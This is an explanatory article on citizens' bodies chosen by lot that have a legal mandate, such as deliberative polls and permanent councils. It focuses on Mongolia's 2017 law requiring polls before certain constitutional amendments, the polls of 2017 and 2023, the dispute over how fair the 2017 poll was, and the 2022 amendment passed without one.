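# Legally mandated deliberative polls and permanent citizens' councils

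## What it means to give a randomly chosen citizens' body a place in law

A citizens' body is a group of people, drawn by lot from the population, who study a public question together and then recommend what should be done. Governments have convened such bodies since the 1970s. Usually a minister or mayor chooses whether to convene one, picks the subject and date, and may ignore the result. A few laws limit that freedom. Mongolian law requires a deliberation among randomly chosen citizens before constitutional amendments. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking Community of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens has chosen subjects for deliberation since 2019, and the regional parliament must debate and answer the resulting recommendations.

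Politicians who have discretion over citizens' bodies can call one when they expect it to agree with them and do without one when they don't. The political scientist Courant (2022), in *Institutionalizing deliberative mini-publics*, finds that most such bodies, past and present, depend on this discretion. A typical citizens' body has whatever rules, staff and powers its sponsor grants it, whereas those of a parliament or a supreme court are fixed. Among 289 cases collected for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, Claudia Chwalisz, in *Reimagining democratic institutions*, counted only 14 that formed part of a lasting arrangement. Chwalisz also helped to design Ostbelgien's council, so she writes as an advocate as well as an analyst.

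The question now arises for artificial intelligence because the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that substantially exceeds human performance at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is, among other things, "strong public buy-in". The statement gives no procedure for establishing that the public agrees, and no government has created one.

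### Choosing people by lot

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lot. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices this way, and common-law countries still choose jurors this way. The modern version usually has two stages, which *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* (Chwalisz, 2021) sets out for public officials. The authority first invites a very large number of randomly chosen residents. The organisers then draw lots among those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the final group resembles the population in age, gender, education and similar characteristics.

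Madrid selected the members of its City Observatory in two draws in early 2019. The city wrote to 30,000 households, and 1,135 people volunteered, fewer than four for every hundred letters. The organisers then drew 49 of them, balancing the group by gender, age and place of residence, which in Madrid is closely tied to income. The second draw can correct for age or district because the organisers know those facts about each volunteer, but it can't correct for how much people like meetings or trust the city hall unless the organisers ask them.

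Random selection is attractive because members do not have to campaign, raise money or think about re-election. They serve intensively for a limited time and then hand over to others. *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2019) traces both this rotation and the lottery back to Athens. The drawback is that nobody voted for the members, which is one reason legislators have been cautious about the powers they give them.

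### The deliberative poll

An ordinary opinion poll records what people think without preparation. James Fishkin, now a professor at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the same people would think after studying the issue. Most people have little reason to do so, since the hours one voter spends reading about pension reform will hardly change the outcome of an election. Social scientists call this rational ignorance. A deliberative poll overcomes it for a few hundred people by having them study an issue over a weekend.

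A deliberative poll, as described in Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling?*, begins with a survey of a random, representative sample. The organisers then invite members of the sample to meet in one place and send them publicly available briefing material that sets out the competing arguments. At the event, participants discuss the subject in small groups with trained moderators and prepare questions, which they put to experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the original questionnaire again.

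Because the first survey comes before the invitation, the organisers can compare the people who attend with those who don't, and check whether the participants are still representative. They can also measure how much opinions have changed, because the questions stay the same.

Participants' opinions often change a lot during a deliberative poll. At a South Korean poll on unification in 2011, the share of participants who thought unification would benefit the country rose from 48 to 73 per cent, and the share who wanted South Korea to have nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 per cent. The changes don't always go in one political direction. In Sofia in 2007, support for keeping the Roma in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent, but agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60 to 69 per cent. In London in 2010, participants became less keen on consulting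 the public about the pay and conditions of members of parliament.

Stanford University presents the second set of answers as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become informed. The figures cannot establish that, because they show only what one sample thought after one weekend with one set of briefing papers, and other papers or experts might have led the participants to different conclusions. The examples are also a selection, published by the centre that collects the fees on the method's trademark. The method could still be useful to a legislature, but whoever approves the briefing papers and words the questionnaire holds real power, so a law on deliberative polls has to specify who does this.

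### The citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a temporary body that also relies on sortition, expert evidence and small-group discussion. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, its members write recommendations, which takes longer than a weekend. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, for instance, scheduled seven long weekends for its 150 members. Assemblies generally seek what Chwalisz calls rough consensus, meaning proposals that a large proportion of the members can at least live with. They vote while working towards it or when they fail to agree.

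Participants in a deliberative poll need not agree on anything, and each fills in the questionnaire alone and in confidence. In an interview for Stanford News' *Collaboration at Stanford leads to Mongolian parliament passing law*, Fishkin argued that this confidentiality frees participants from the pressure jurors feel to go along with the majority when they have to reach a verdict.

A deliberative poll gives a parliament less detailed information than a citizens' assembly does. *Deliberative polling*, by the British participation charity Involve, points out that a poll does not necessarily produce anything qualitative. A parliament may therefore learn that support for a measure collapsed without learning why. Poll participants also cannot add an answer to the questionnaire, whereas an assembly can propose a solution that no party had thought of or attach conditions to its approval. A deliberative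 poll is thus better suited to a parliament that already has a draft, such as a constitutional amendment, and an assembly to a problem that has no agreed answer yet.

### Legal powers, from weakest to strongest

Either kind of body can have a great deal of legal power or none. If a town council wants to sell the public swimming pool, for example, a group of randomly chosen residents can respond in different ways depending on which of six powers the law gives them.

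The weakest legal form is a duty to convene. For example, a law might bar a council from selling its swimming pool until it has held a citizens' deliberation about the sale, but the council could then sell regardless of what the residents thought. France has had a duty of this kind since 2011 for changes to its bioethics laws. In the Polish city of Gdańsk, the mayor has to organise a citizens' assembly if 5,000 residents sign a request for one.

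Power over the agenda lets the residents decide what to discuss. They can discuss the pool even if the councillors would rather hear their views on parking. Ostbelgien's council has this power, which prevents the most common evasion, consulting citizens only on harmless subjects.

A duty to respond applies after the citizens have deliberated. If they recommend keeping a local pool, for example, the councillors have to debate the recommendation and give their reasons if they reject it. In Brussels, committees of 45 citizens and 15 members of the regional parliament write joint recommendations. The parliament and the regional government have six months to answer each one in writing, or nine if other parliamentary committees are concerned. The parliament also decides whether a committee meets at all, so Brussels has a duty to respond but no general duty to convene.

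The next power is the right to introduce a bill that the council must vote on. Residents might, for example, draft a measure to keep the local swimming pool open and raise the entrance fee. Under rules that Paris adopted in 2021, the city's permanent citizens' assembly can forward the proposals of a smaller citizens' jury as a local bill, which the city council then passes or defeats. Councillors still make the final decision, but they have to make it in public.

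If a body of randomly chosen residents has the right to send a question to voters, it can put the sale of a pool on the ballot even if the council objects. The 49 members of Madrid's City Observatory briefly held this right. How much power it gives them depends on a separate rule, which determines whether the referendum binds the authorities or only advises them.

Binding power is the strongest of the six. If the residents vote to keep the pool, it stays, and no other body has to approve. Criminal juries in common-law countries exercise something like this when they acquit a defendant. But Courant found no body chosen by lot that had binding power over public policy. Politicians or the whole electorate made the final decision in every case.

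The ranking is based on how much elected politicians can still prevent, and a law can grant a later power without the earlier ones. For example, a body could have the right to put questions to voters but never meet, because the law does not require anyone to convene it.

### Permanence, legal basis and power over the outcome

A citizens' body can be permanent without a statute, and one that has a statute may still have no say in the result. Veri and Stojanović (2026), in *Does Federalism Facilitate Permanent Minipublics?*, treat recurrence as separate from legal embedding, which depends on how clearly a law or constitution defines a body's purpose, authority and continuity. Lisbon's citizens' council met every year from 2022 to 2025 with the city's authorisation, but no legal framework defines its role, so a future city government could stop convening it.

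Making a body permanent doesn't give it power either. Since 1969 France has had a High Council of the Military Function, whose members are drawn by lot from the armed forces and advise the defence minister on soldiers' conditions. Courant considers it the oldest permanent body of its kind, although Veri and Stojanović exclude it because its membership mirrors the army rather than society. After more than half a century, its role is still advisory. Milan's permanent climate assembly similarly monitors the city's Air and Climate Plan and makes proposals, according to Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution*.

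A legal basis can exist with neither of the other two. The Japanese cities of Yoshikawa and Iwakura have laws that set out how to run a citizens' deliberation, including random selection and payment of the participants, but let the city government decide whether to hold one. Chwalisz reports that these laws have not clearly led to more deliberations than other Japanese localities hold, though they may keep up the quality of those that do take place. The Australian state of Victoria went further and required local councils to use "deliberative engagement practices" when they draw up their main plans. Its act does not define the term, so councils have wide latitude in deciding what counts.

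A politician's decision alone can also give a citizens' body power over the outcome. In December 2015, more than 300 residents of Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia's capital, spent two days weighing 14 infrastructure projects that the city might pay for with borrowed money. Local media had reported that the mayor favoured a metro, but support for it fell once participants saw the estimated cost, and they ranked heating and insulation for schools first. The mayor then ordered the city to follow their ranking, more than a year before Mongolia had any law on the subject. In 2014, the council of Darebin in Australia promised in advance to accept a citizens' jury's spending list for a two-million-dollar fund on an "all or nothing" basis, and it kept the promise. Both groups had more influence on these occasions than most bodies backed by statute, but residents of either city had no legal right to the same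 treatment the next time.

The usual case for legislation is that a new government can more easily scrap a body that no law protects. Chwalisz is surely right about this, but her own example, Madrid's City Observatory, shows how little protection some laws give. The Observatory was based on a regulation passed in January 2019. The city's government changed in May, and by February 2020 the Observatory was again a committee of politicians and civil servants. Denmark's parliament created a public board in 1985 to involve citizens in judging new technology, and abolished it as a publicly funded institution by law in 2011. An ordinary majority can usually repeal any rule that it can pass, so the protection depends on cross-party support and on the level of law that contains the rule. The Austrian state of Vorarlberg chose a higher level when it wrote a reference to citizens' councils into its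 constitution in 2013.

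## Mongolia's law: a deliberative poll before certain constitutional amendments

Stanford News cites Fishkin as saying that Mongolia was the first country to make the deliberative poll part of its law. The politician behind the law was Gombojavyn Zandanshatar, Mongolia's foreign minister from 2009 to 2012. He learned of the method while he was a visiting scholar at Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law from 2014 to 2016, according to the center's *Mongolia adopts deliberative method developed by Stanford professor*.

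Mongolia's first deliberative poll, held in Ulaanbaatar in December 2015, covered 14 infrastructure projects that had come out of several years of public meetings. Among the 317 participants, support for eight projects changed significantly, and nearly all 14 moved up or down the ranking. In 2016 the city adopted the resulting Action Plan as a binding resolution. The city was going to build something in any case and needed to decide which projects to build first. A constitutional amendment is a harder subject for a poll, because parliament can also decide not to amend the constitution.

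In the 2016 election the Mongolian People's Party won 45 per cent of the vote and 65 of the 76 seats in the State Great Khural, Mongolia's parliament, enough to amend the constitution without any other party. The law professor Odonkhuu (2017) writes in *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform* that the party had promised to do so only after "asking the people". The previous amendments, in 2000, had passed behind closed doors. Zandanshatar, by then a member of parliament and an adviser to Fishkin's centre at Stanford, proposed the deliberative poll to keep the party's promise.

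Parliament passed two acts on 9 February 2017. The Law on Deliberative Polling governs when and how public authorities hold polls. The other act added clauses 5.3.3 and 5.3.4 to the 2010 law on the procedure for amending the constitution. These clauses determine what effect a national poll has on parliament.

### Which amendments require a poll

Clause 5.3.3 requires a deliberative poll for only some constitutional amendments, although CDDRL, Stanford News and The Asia Foundation all described the new law as requiring one before parliament could amend the constitution. The procedure law, the Parliament of Mongolia's *Монгол Улсын Үндсэн хуульд нэмэлт, өөрчлөлт оруулах журмын тухай* (2010), requires a poll only for changes to four provisions. In 2017, those provisions covered the following matters.

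| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 5(4) | The state regulates the economy to protect economic security and promote development |
| Article 20 | The State Great Khural is the highest organ of state power and alone holds legislative power |
| Article 30(1) | The president is head of state and embodies the unity of the people |
| Article 41(1) | The prime minister leads the government and answers to parliament for carrying out the laws |

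These are general statements, and the rules that politicians usually fight over are in other articles. Article 21 sets the number of chambers and members of parliament, Article 30(2) sets the president's term, and Article 31 sets how the president is elected. On a literal reading of clause 5.3.3, parliament could end the popular election of the president without holding a deliberative poll, as long as the president remained head of state.

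Parliament has asked about far more than the four provisions. Its topics for the first national poll, in April 2017, included the civil service, local government and the appointment of judges. The government followed the recommendations of the 2023 national poll in preparing that year's draft amendment. The National Legal Institute of Mongolia's *Үндсэн хуульд оруулах өөрчлөлтийн төслийн 21 дүгээр зүйлийн 21.1 дэх хэсэг* (2023) examines whether the draft's new wording of Article 21(1) was compatible with Mongolia's treaties.

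The broader description of the law has some basis. The Law on Deliberative Polling contains its own list of subjects that require a poll. *Legal framework for citizen participation* (Badnaa, 2025) summarises the first, in clause 6.1.1, as the grounds and requirements for parliament to consider amending the constitution. That wording mentions no particular articles and could cover every amendment.

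But the law's sponsor and an early critic both took the duty to cover only some amendments. Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017), in *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*, wrote that parliament needed a poll before considering changes to a few crucial provisions, and Odonkhuu likewise wrote of certain provisions. Clause 5.3.4 also links the two laws, because it covers polls held under clause 6.1.1 on the matters listed in clause 5.3.3. The most natural reading is that the polling law makes constitutional amendment a subject that requires a poll, and the procedure law specifies which amendments count.

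### Why the poll is not a veto

If the participants support an amendment to one of the four provisions, clause 5.3.4 obliges parliament to take up the matter and, where necessary, set up a working group to draft the text. Parliament doesn't have to adopt anything. If the participants oppose the amendment, neither clause specifies a consequence. Parliament has met its obligation by holding the poll, and the rejected proposal can still go forward as a bill.

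The law therefore lets a poll start a parliamentary debate but not prevent one. It contains a duty to convene and part of a duty to respond, because parliament must consider a supported amendment but clause 5.3.4 does not require it to give reasons for voting the amendment down. In 2017 the drafters left out two proposals that the participants had rejected, but they did so for political reasons, and no clause required it.

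A real veto would require a rule that parliament may not adopt an amendment the participants have rejected. An ordinary statute probably could not impose that rule, because the constitution itself gives three-quarters of parliament the power to amend it. Creating a veto would probably require amending the constitution first.

The duty to debate has more force when the topics come from outside parliament. In 2017 parliament chose the topics itself, so a favourable result could only oblige it to consider something it had already decided to ask about. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*, experts, organisations and members of the public sent in nearly 1,100 suggestions in 2023, which the Deliberative Council, the committee that organises the poll, then screened.

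Clause 5.3.4 also doesn't define support. Participants in 2017 rated each proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 as the midpoint. Fishkin and Zandanshatar explain that these ratings were the basis for recommending which proposals had strong enough support to merit consideration. An average of 5.5 could mean weak support or near indifference. Because the statute sets no threshold, the people who write the recommendations have considerable influence over whether parliament's duty applies.

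### Two articles that parliament may not amend

Clause 5.2.2 of the procedure law lists provisions that parliament may not amend at all. Articles 20 and 30(1) are on that list, although clause 5.3.3 requires a poll before parliament amends them.

The Mongolian text of clause 5.2.2 flatly prohibits amendments to the listed provisions, so this is not a translation error. The list is also not simply a leftover from 2010, because a note beneath it records a change on 9 February 2017, the day parliament added the clauses on polling. The published text notes no later change to the list.

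The forbidden list includes Article 5(1) to 5(3) but not 5(4), and Article 41(2) but not 41(1). The two missing provisions are the other two that need a poll. Parliament may have taken them off the list in 2017 so that it could amend them after a poll, and then failed to do the same for Articles 20 and 30(1). This is a guess from the wording. Neither Odonkhuu nor Fishkin and Zandanshatar mention the overlap.

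As written, the contradiction could block an amendment. Parliament may not discuss an amendment until someone with the right to propose legislation submits a draft. Only the president, the government and members of parliament have that right, and the procedure law bars them from submitting drafts on the provisions in clause 5.2.2. If a poll supported a change to Article 20, parliament would have to take the matter up, but nobody could lawfully submit a draft for it to debate. A court could treat the poll requirement as an exception to the ban, on the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one. Otherwise, a mandatory poll can lead to an amendment only for Articles 5(4) and 41(1).

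### The Deliberative Council

Parliament appoints the Deliberative Council by resolution. According to the Parliament of Mongolia's *Монгол Улсын Үндсэн хуульд нэмэлт, өөрчлөлт оруулах асуудлаар анхдугаар зөвлөлдөх санал асуулга* (2017), it named eight members on 7 April 2017, three weeks before the first national poll. They included a former foreign minister, the head lama of Mongolia's main Buddhist monastery, the president of the chamber of commerce, an adviser to a network of non-governmental organisations and several academics. The Parliament of Mongolia reported in January 2023 that it had debated a resolution to set up a new council and that some of its members had asked for female candidates.

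According to early press reports, the council can have 5 to 11 members. The 2017 council had eight, which fits that range, but neither the resolution nor Badnaa's summary of the statute confirms the limits.

By law, council members must be independent professionals with relevant knowledge and experience. Odonkhuu objects that the law does not adequately protect their independence. The majority party chose all eight members in 2017. A general requirement of independence is hard to enforce when the politicians who want the amendments also decide whether members meet it. Parliament could have reduced the problem by reserving some appointments for the opposition or for outside bodies such as universities and the bar association.

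The council administers the poll, writes the questions, nominates the experts who answer participants and sends recommendations to parliament. Fishkin and Zandanshatar, who call it the Advisory Group, credit it with final authority over the process and its recommendations. They add that two cross-party working groups had prepared the initial agenda after public consultations. But the resolution that created the council fixed the topics in an annex. The first council could decide how to ask about a second chamber of parliament, for example, but not whether to ask about it.

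### The sample and the money

The polling law requires a professional survey organisation to select the participants. In 2017 the National Statistical Office did this, interviewing 1,515 people and inviting 785 of them to the deliberation. According to Fishkin and Zandanshatar, the law required more than half of those interviewed to be invited. The Parliament of Mongolia's *Commencement of the Deliberative Meetings* (2023) gives a similar minimum of 50 per cent of the first-stage respondents, selected at random.

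The minimum applies to invitations, not attendance. The statute also sets a minimum level of participation, but neither Fishkin and Zandanshatar nor Badnaa gives the figure. Only 669 people took part in 2017, about 44 per cent of those interviewed, and the poll was still valid. The random draw matters because the organisers already have each person's first answers when they send the invitations, and could otherwise invite only people whose answers suited them.

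Parliament set the 2017 budget at 250 million tugriks, then roughly 100,000 US dollars, and ordered the government to pay it. Press reports described a rule that donations could cover at most 40 per cent of a poll's cost. Parliament's resolution does not mention donations, so it can't be used to check this. Some limit would make sense, since a company with an interest in an amendment could otherwise pay for the consultation on it.

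### Parks, local funds and petitions

The polling law makes polls compulsory on three subjects, one of which is constitutional change. According to Badnaa, local authorities must also hold polls on projects paid for by local development funds and on plans for parts of towns, such as public parks and green areas. In these local polls, as in the Ulaanbaatar poll of 2015, residents compare practical uses of land or money rather than consider a constitutional amendment.

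Authorities may also hold polls on other matters of public interest. The statutory definition covers polls before a decision and polls on how officials are carrying out a decision they have already made. Residents can request a poll, and the authority must consider the request if it comes from more than 500 permanent residents of the capital, 300 of an urban district, 100 of a province or 50 of a rural district. These thresholds are low, but the authority can refuse the request, whereas the mayor of Gdańsk must grant a petition that has enough signatures.

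Mongolian authorities do not always carry out their legal duties to involve citizens. Badnaa cites a monitoring study of the 181 laws that provided for citizen participation in 2018. It found that authorities fully implemented 30 per cent of the provisions, partly implemented 44 per cent and did not implement the remaining 26 per cent. The causes included missing budgets and no clearly responsible authority. The figures cover many kinds of participation and do not show how often local governments hold the polls the law requires of them.

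### From a poll to an amendment

After a national poll, the Deliberative Council sends its recommendations to parliament, which can modify or reject them. The recommendations then have to be turned into a draft, which a parliamentary working group did in 2017 and the government did in 2023. Before submitting the draft, the sponsor asks the president and the government for their opinions. If they don't reply within 30 days, the sponsor can treat them as having no comment.

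Parliament must begin debating the draft within a month of receiving it, with three-quarters of all members present (57 of 76 in 2017). The draft goes through three readings, at least seven working days apart. At the first reading, two-thirds of the members present must agree to continue. Because clause 5.3.4 requires parliament to take the matter up, this vote is the earliest point at which a proposal with the participants' support can fail.

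At the second reading, members of parliament vote on every clause separately, and each needs the support of three-quarters of all members. They repeat the clause-by-clause vote at the third reading and drop any clause that falls short. The whole amendment then needs three-quarters as well. These requirements are the same whether nine in ten poll participants supported the amendment or only a narrow majority did.

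The other route is a referendum, which two-thirds of all members can call after the debate at the second reading. The result is valid if more than half of registered voters take part, and the amendment passes if a majority of those voting approve it. If turnout is too low or voters reject the amendment, parliament may not return to the matter for eight years. The constitution lets parliament decide whether to hold a referendum, and Badnaa notes that Mongolia has not held a national one since the 1945 vote on independence.

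A deliberative poll provides evidence about informed opinion at the start of the process, when parliament can still easily change the text. It cannot replace either vote, and whether its results matter later depends on how much members of parliament fear going against them.

### If parliament skips a required poll

Clause 1.2 of the procedure law makes it an offence against the constitutional order to attempt or conspire to amend the constitution outside the law's rules. The clause was presumably written for something like a coup, and it is unclear whether it would cover an amendment passed without the required poll. It specifies no penalty, and a prosecutor would have to bring the case against people who had just won a three-quarters majority in parliament.

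The most practical safeguard applies earlier, when an amendment is submitted. Its sponsor must attach an explanation proving that it complies with the principles in Article 5 of the procedure law, which includes the duty to hold a poll. A sponsor who had skipped the poll would have to explain why in writing. But the law does not specify who should reject a draft if the explanation is missing or false.

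The Constitutional Court can send parliament an opinion, which members must hear at the first reading but need not follow. Challenging an amendment after its adoption would be difficult, because the duty to hold a poll comes from an ordinary statute and the court's task is to protect the constitution. The challenger could argue that the constitution gives citizens a right to take part directly in state affairs, which the polling law is meant to secure. Even that argument would be unavailable if voters had approved the amendment in a referendum, because the procedure law forbids the court to review such amendments.

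The president has seven working days to veto an amendment whose content conflicts with the constitution. A missing poll is a fault in the procedure, so the veto power does not clearly cover it. Parliament can also override a veto with the votes of two-thirds of the members present, which is fewer votes than it needed to pass the amendment.

Parliament could also avoid a poll by repealing clause 5.3.3 beforehand. It has changed an inconvenient procedural rule before. In 2017 the referendum law required 65 days' notice of a constitutional referendum held together with an election. As Odonkhuu recounts, parliament missed the deadline for that June's presidential election, and on 2 June it cut the notice period to 21 days. It gave up the plan only after critics objected that voters could not learn enough about the amendments in three weeks.

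## What Mongolia's polls of 2017 and 2023 found and what parliament did

Parliament held its first national deliberative poll on 29 and 30 April 2017, eleven weeks after it passed the polling law, and its second in February 2023. It amended the constitution in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The 2019 and 2023 amendments each followed a poll. Parliament made the August 2022 amendment without one, ten days after a court ruling, so that amendment is the best test of when the law requires a poll.

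### The poll of April 2017

The first national poll had an unusually high response rate. The National Statistical Office drew 1,568 adults at random, and 1,515 of them gave a first interview. It then invited 785 people, of whom 669 (85 per cent) came to Ulaanbaatar and stayed for the whole weekend. Participedia's *Nationwide Deliberative Polling on Constitutional Amendment of Mongolia, 2017*, a student's case study, gives part of the explanation. Interviewers had asked people whether they could travel to the capital, and the office drew the 785 from those who said yes.

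The agenda had six themes: the balance between parliament and government, the president's powers, the civil service, local government, the accountability of officials and courts, and a second chamber of parliament. Mongolia's parliament set these themes in a resolution that also listed concrete proposals. Those on the balance of powers, for instance, included letting the prime minister choose the cabinet and allowing at most a third of ministers to sit in parliament. The briefing book divided the six themes into 18 proposals.

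Fishkin and Zandanshatar published the answers to the most disputed proposals, and to some of the arguments for and against them.

| Statement | Agreed before (%) | Agreed after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament should have two chambers | 61 | 30 |
| A second chamber would oversee the lower house effectively | 70 | 38 |
| The same parties would control both chambers | 43 | 59 |
| A second chamber would create too many politicians | 48 | 57 |
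| The president should serve a single six-year term | 61.5 | 41 |
| Parliament and local councillors should elect the president for that term | 36 | 33 |
| An indirectly elected president would be acceptable to all sides | 55 | 38 |
| A directly elected president can better speak for everyone | 84 | 80 |
| The prime minister should appoint and dismiss ministers | 57 | 73 |

The questions about arguments help to explain the result on the second chamber. Participants arrived thinking that a second chamber would oversee the lower house, but many left thinking that the same parties would control both chambers. A deliberative poll can give a parliament some of the reasons behind a change of opinion, if the organisers anticipated those reasons when they wrote the questionnaire.

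Support for electing the president indirectly was already low before deliberation, and its fall from 36 to 33 per cent was not statistically significant. Support for the single six-year term, which was part of the same plan, fell much more. Accounts of the poll nonetheless often name indirect election and the second chamber as the two proposals that deliberation defeated.

Of the ten proposals that participants rated highest, nine concerned the civil service and the judiciary, particularly protecting them from political interference. The tenth concerned the prime minister's power over the cabinet. Many of the ten had also scored well in the first interviews, so the weekend mostly confirmed their popularity.

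### The amendment of November 2019

The Deliberative Council sent parliament its recommendations on 3 May 2017. Two days later the speaker set up a working group of 26 members from the majority and minority parties. The group submitted a draft on 25 May that included neither a second chamber nor an indirectly elected president. The work then slowed. In July the ruling party's candidate lost the presidential election, and soon afterwards the prime minister lost a vote of no confidence.

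Stanford's pages give different dates for the first constitutional amendment after the poll. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia* dates it to 2017, the year of the poll, while CDDRL gives the correct date, 14 November 2019. A list of amendments on the Mongolian parliament's website has none between 2000 and 2019, and Fishkin and Zandanshatar wrote in September 2017 that parliament had yet to consider the draft. The 2017 date may come from confusing the amendment with the polling law. CDDRL also describes the 2019 decision as a two-thirds vote, although an amendment needs three-quarters of all members.

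The amendment allowed the prime minister to appoint and dismiss ministers, as 73 per cent of the participants had wanted. Ganbaatar, a doctoral student who has analysed the change, writes that parliament had previously voted on each minister separately and that its members lobbied for the posts. The amendment also allowed only the prime minister and four other cabinet members to sit in parliament, which was stricter than the limit of one-third on the 2017 agenda.

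In 2019, parliament adopted half of the plan for the presidency. It kept direct elections but added the single six-year term to the constitution. Only 41 per cent of the poll's participants had supported such a term after deliberating, down from 61.5 per cent before. Fishkin and Zandanshatar had written in 2017 that the poll appeared to have screened out the whole plan.

Zandanshatar, who became speaker of parliament, later wrote to Fishkin that most of the major changes could be "traced back to the key issues the citizens discussed". This measure overstates the participants' influence, because it includes the single term, which they discussed but parliament adopted against their advice. Participedia's case study is more critical and points out that the amendment neglected the protection of the civil service from politics, which the participants had ranked near the top.

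### The dispute over the fairness of the 2017 poll

Odonkhuu published his criticism in June 2017, while the draft was open for public comment. The ruling Mongolian People's Party could amend the constitution alone, and it had appointed the whole Deliberative Council and chosen the themes. He argued that without safeguards, a poll under these conditions could merely lend legitimacy to the people pushing for the reforms.

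Whoever set the themes could introduce new ideas and leave out ideas that participants had. Odonkhuu writes that a second chamber, and a state with five branches instead of three, were unfamiliar ideas in Mongolian politics and scholarship until they appeared in the poll. The Asia Foundation's *Deliberative Polling and the Future of Mongolia's Constitution* (2017) describes a woman from Huvsgal province who left the event wanting to elect her local governor. The only proposal about local governors in parliament's list would instead have had the governor one level up appoint the governors of the smallest units.

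Odonkhuu's second complaint is about the information participants received. By his account, nearly all the experts favoured giving the Public Service Council, which oversees the civil service, a place in the constitution. Participants got the briefing booklet only on the day. It spent five pages on a proposed State Control Organization, modelled on a Taiwanese institution, which it called "the best model", and one or two pages on each of the 13 other issues. Odonkhuu also objects to leading questions. One, as he quotes it, asked whether the present system for holding senior officials accountable worked well, and then what people thought of a constitutional body for accountability. He thought most people would probably favour such a body because corruption was a common worry.

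Fishkin and Zandanshatar replied in September. They say that two of the questions Odonkhuu quotes are not in the questionnaire, and that he quotes another without its opening text. In it, participants read that many people had not thought about the proposals and that they could say if they hadn't either, and they were given a scale from strong opposition to strong support. They write that almost everyone received the booklet before the weekend or on arrival. It had 59 pages, including one page for each of the 18 proposals with the main arguments for and against side by side.

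Fishkin and Zandanshatar have the stronger argument about the questionnaire because they can point to a published text. But a proposal can be vague even if its answer options are balanced. Parliament's resolution proposed making the principles for appointing judges clear. Odonkhuu criticises almost exactly this wording and may have taken it from the resolution. Few people would oppose clear principles, and their support does not show who they think should appoint the judges.

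The reply about the booklet is weaker. According to the reply, participants received it on arrival, which supports much of the complaint about timing, since people who get 59 pages at the start of a two-day event will not read them all. The total length doesn't answer Odonkhuu's objection, which was to how the pages were divided. The tables of arguments are a better answer, though they do not show whether the other pages on the State Control Organization were fair.

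Most participants found the briefing materials (79 per cent) and the sessions with experts (82.5 per cent) valuable. Only 68 per cent agreed that their moderator had tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments, and 17 per cent, or about 115 people, thought the moderator had sometimes tried to influence them. These ratings are useful evidence about the discussions but less useful for judging the briefing, because participants new to a subject cannot easily notice that an argument is missing.

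Fishkin and Zandanshatar's best evidence is that the participants backed neither indirect presidential elections, whose main supporter was the ruling party, nor a second chamber, whose main supporter was the opposition Democratic Party. The ruling party would hardly have produced that result if it had been able to produce whatever answers it wanted, so choosing the themes and the council did not give it control over the answers.

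It did have more control over what happened to the answers, and Odonkhuu's case is strongest here. The working group cited the participants' general support for accountability as a reason to put a State Control Organization in the constitution, but the Deliberative Council had noted in its recommendations that the participants received information about ways to ensure accountability, not about creating a constitutional body. The working group also treated support for clearer rules on appointing judges as a reason to let parliament, instead of the president, appoint the Supreme Court. Fishkin and Zandanshatar address neither example.

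Both men also had a stake in the poll's reputation. Zandanshatar had proposed the law and sat in parliament for the ruling party, and Fishkin's centre at Stanford had given technical advice. Their conclusion that the poll represented what the whole country would think after studying the issues therefore calls for caution, though their stake is no reason to doubt the percentages, which came from the National Statistical Office.

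The evidence suggests that the participants deliberated freely and that politicians then interpreted their answers loosely. The poll was a good check on specific proposals with advocates on each side, such as a second chamber, but a poor check on broad aims that everyone shares, because the drafters could later present almost any institution as serving those aims.

### August 2022: an amendment without a poll

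On 15 August 2022 the Constitutional Court struck down the 2019 limit on how many ministers could sit in parliament. According to The UB Post's *Will the Constitution be amended again?*, a lawyer and a member of parliament were among those who had complained to the court. The court reasoned that the limit weakened the prime minister and restricted the rights of members of parliament, contrary to the core of the constitution. Until then the court had reviewed only how parliament passed amendments, not their content.

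After the ruling, the constitution still contained a sentence that the court had declared unconstitutional, and parliament wanted to delete it. The ordinary procedure was an obstacle because it bars parliament from amending the same matter again within eight years, requires the sponsor to justify the draft and collect opinions on it, and requires at least seven working days between readings.

On 24 August parliament passed a law that created a fast track for amendments following a Constitutional Court ruling. The text, published by parliament, cuts the three readings to two and lets parliament set aside all the obstacles just listed. Zandanshatar, who sponsored the polling law, signed the fast-track law as speaker.

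Sixty-two members submitted the amendment on 25 August, and parliament passed it the same day. The committee minutes, the State Great Khural's *Монгол Улсын Их Хурлын 2022 оны ээлжит бус чуулганы* (2022), show that the committee met for the second reading from 15:13 to 15:16. No member asked a question or spoke on the draft.

Parliament held no national deliberative poll beforehand. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll* describes the February 2023 poll, and the only earlier one was in April 2017. Ten days would have been too short anyway to interview a national sample and bring half of it to the capital.

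Parliament's legal ground for omitting a poll was most likely that the procedure law requires one for only four provisions, and Article 39, which contained the limit on ministers, is not among them. The fast track supports this reading, because parliament listed the rules it wanted to be able to ignore and did not include the duty to hold a poll. Its lawyers would presumably have included that duty if they had thought it covered every amendment.

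Another possible justification is that parliament was only carrying out a judgment. The UB Post quotes a statement from the session that the changes were made "in accordance with the decisions made by the Constitutional Court". But the fast track contains no general exemption from polls for amendments that carry out court rulings. If a future ruling concerned one of the four provisions, the duty to hold a poll would still apply, but it would be hard to enforce because the sponsor would no longer have to attach the explanation showing that the amendment complied with it.

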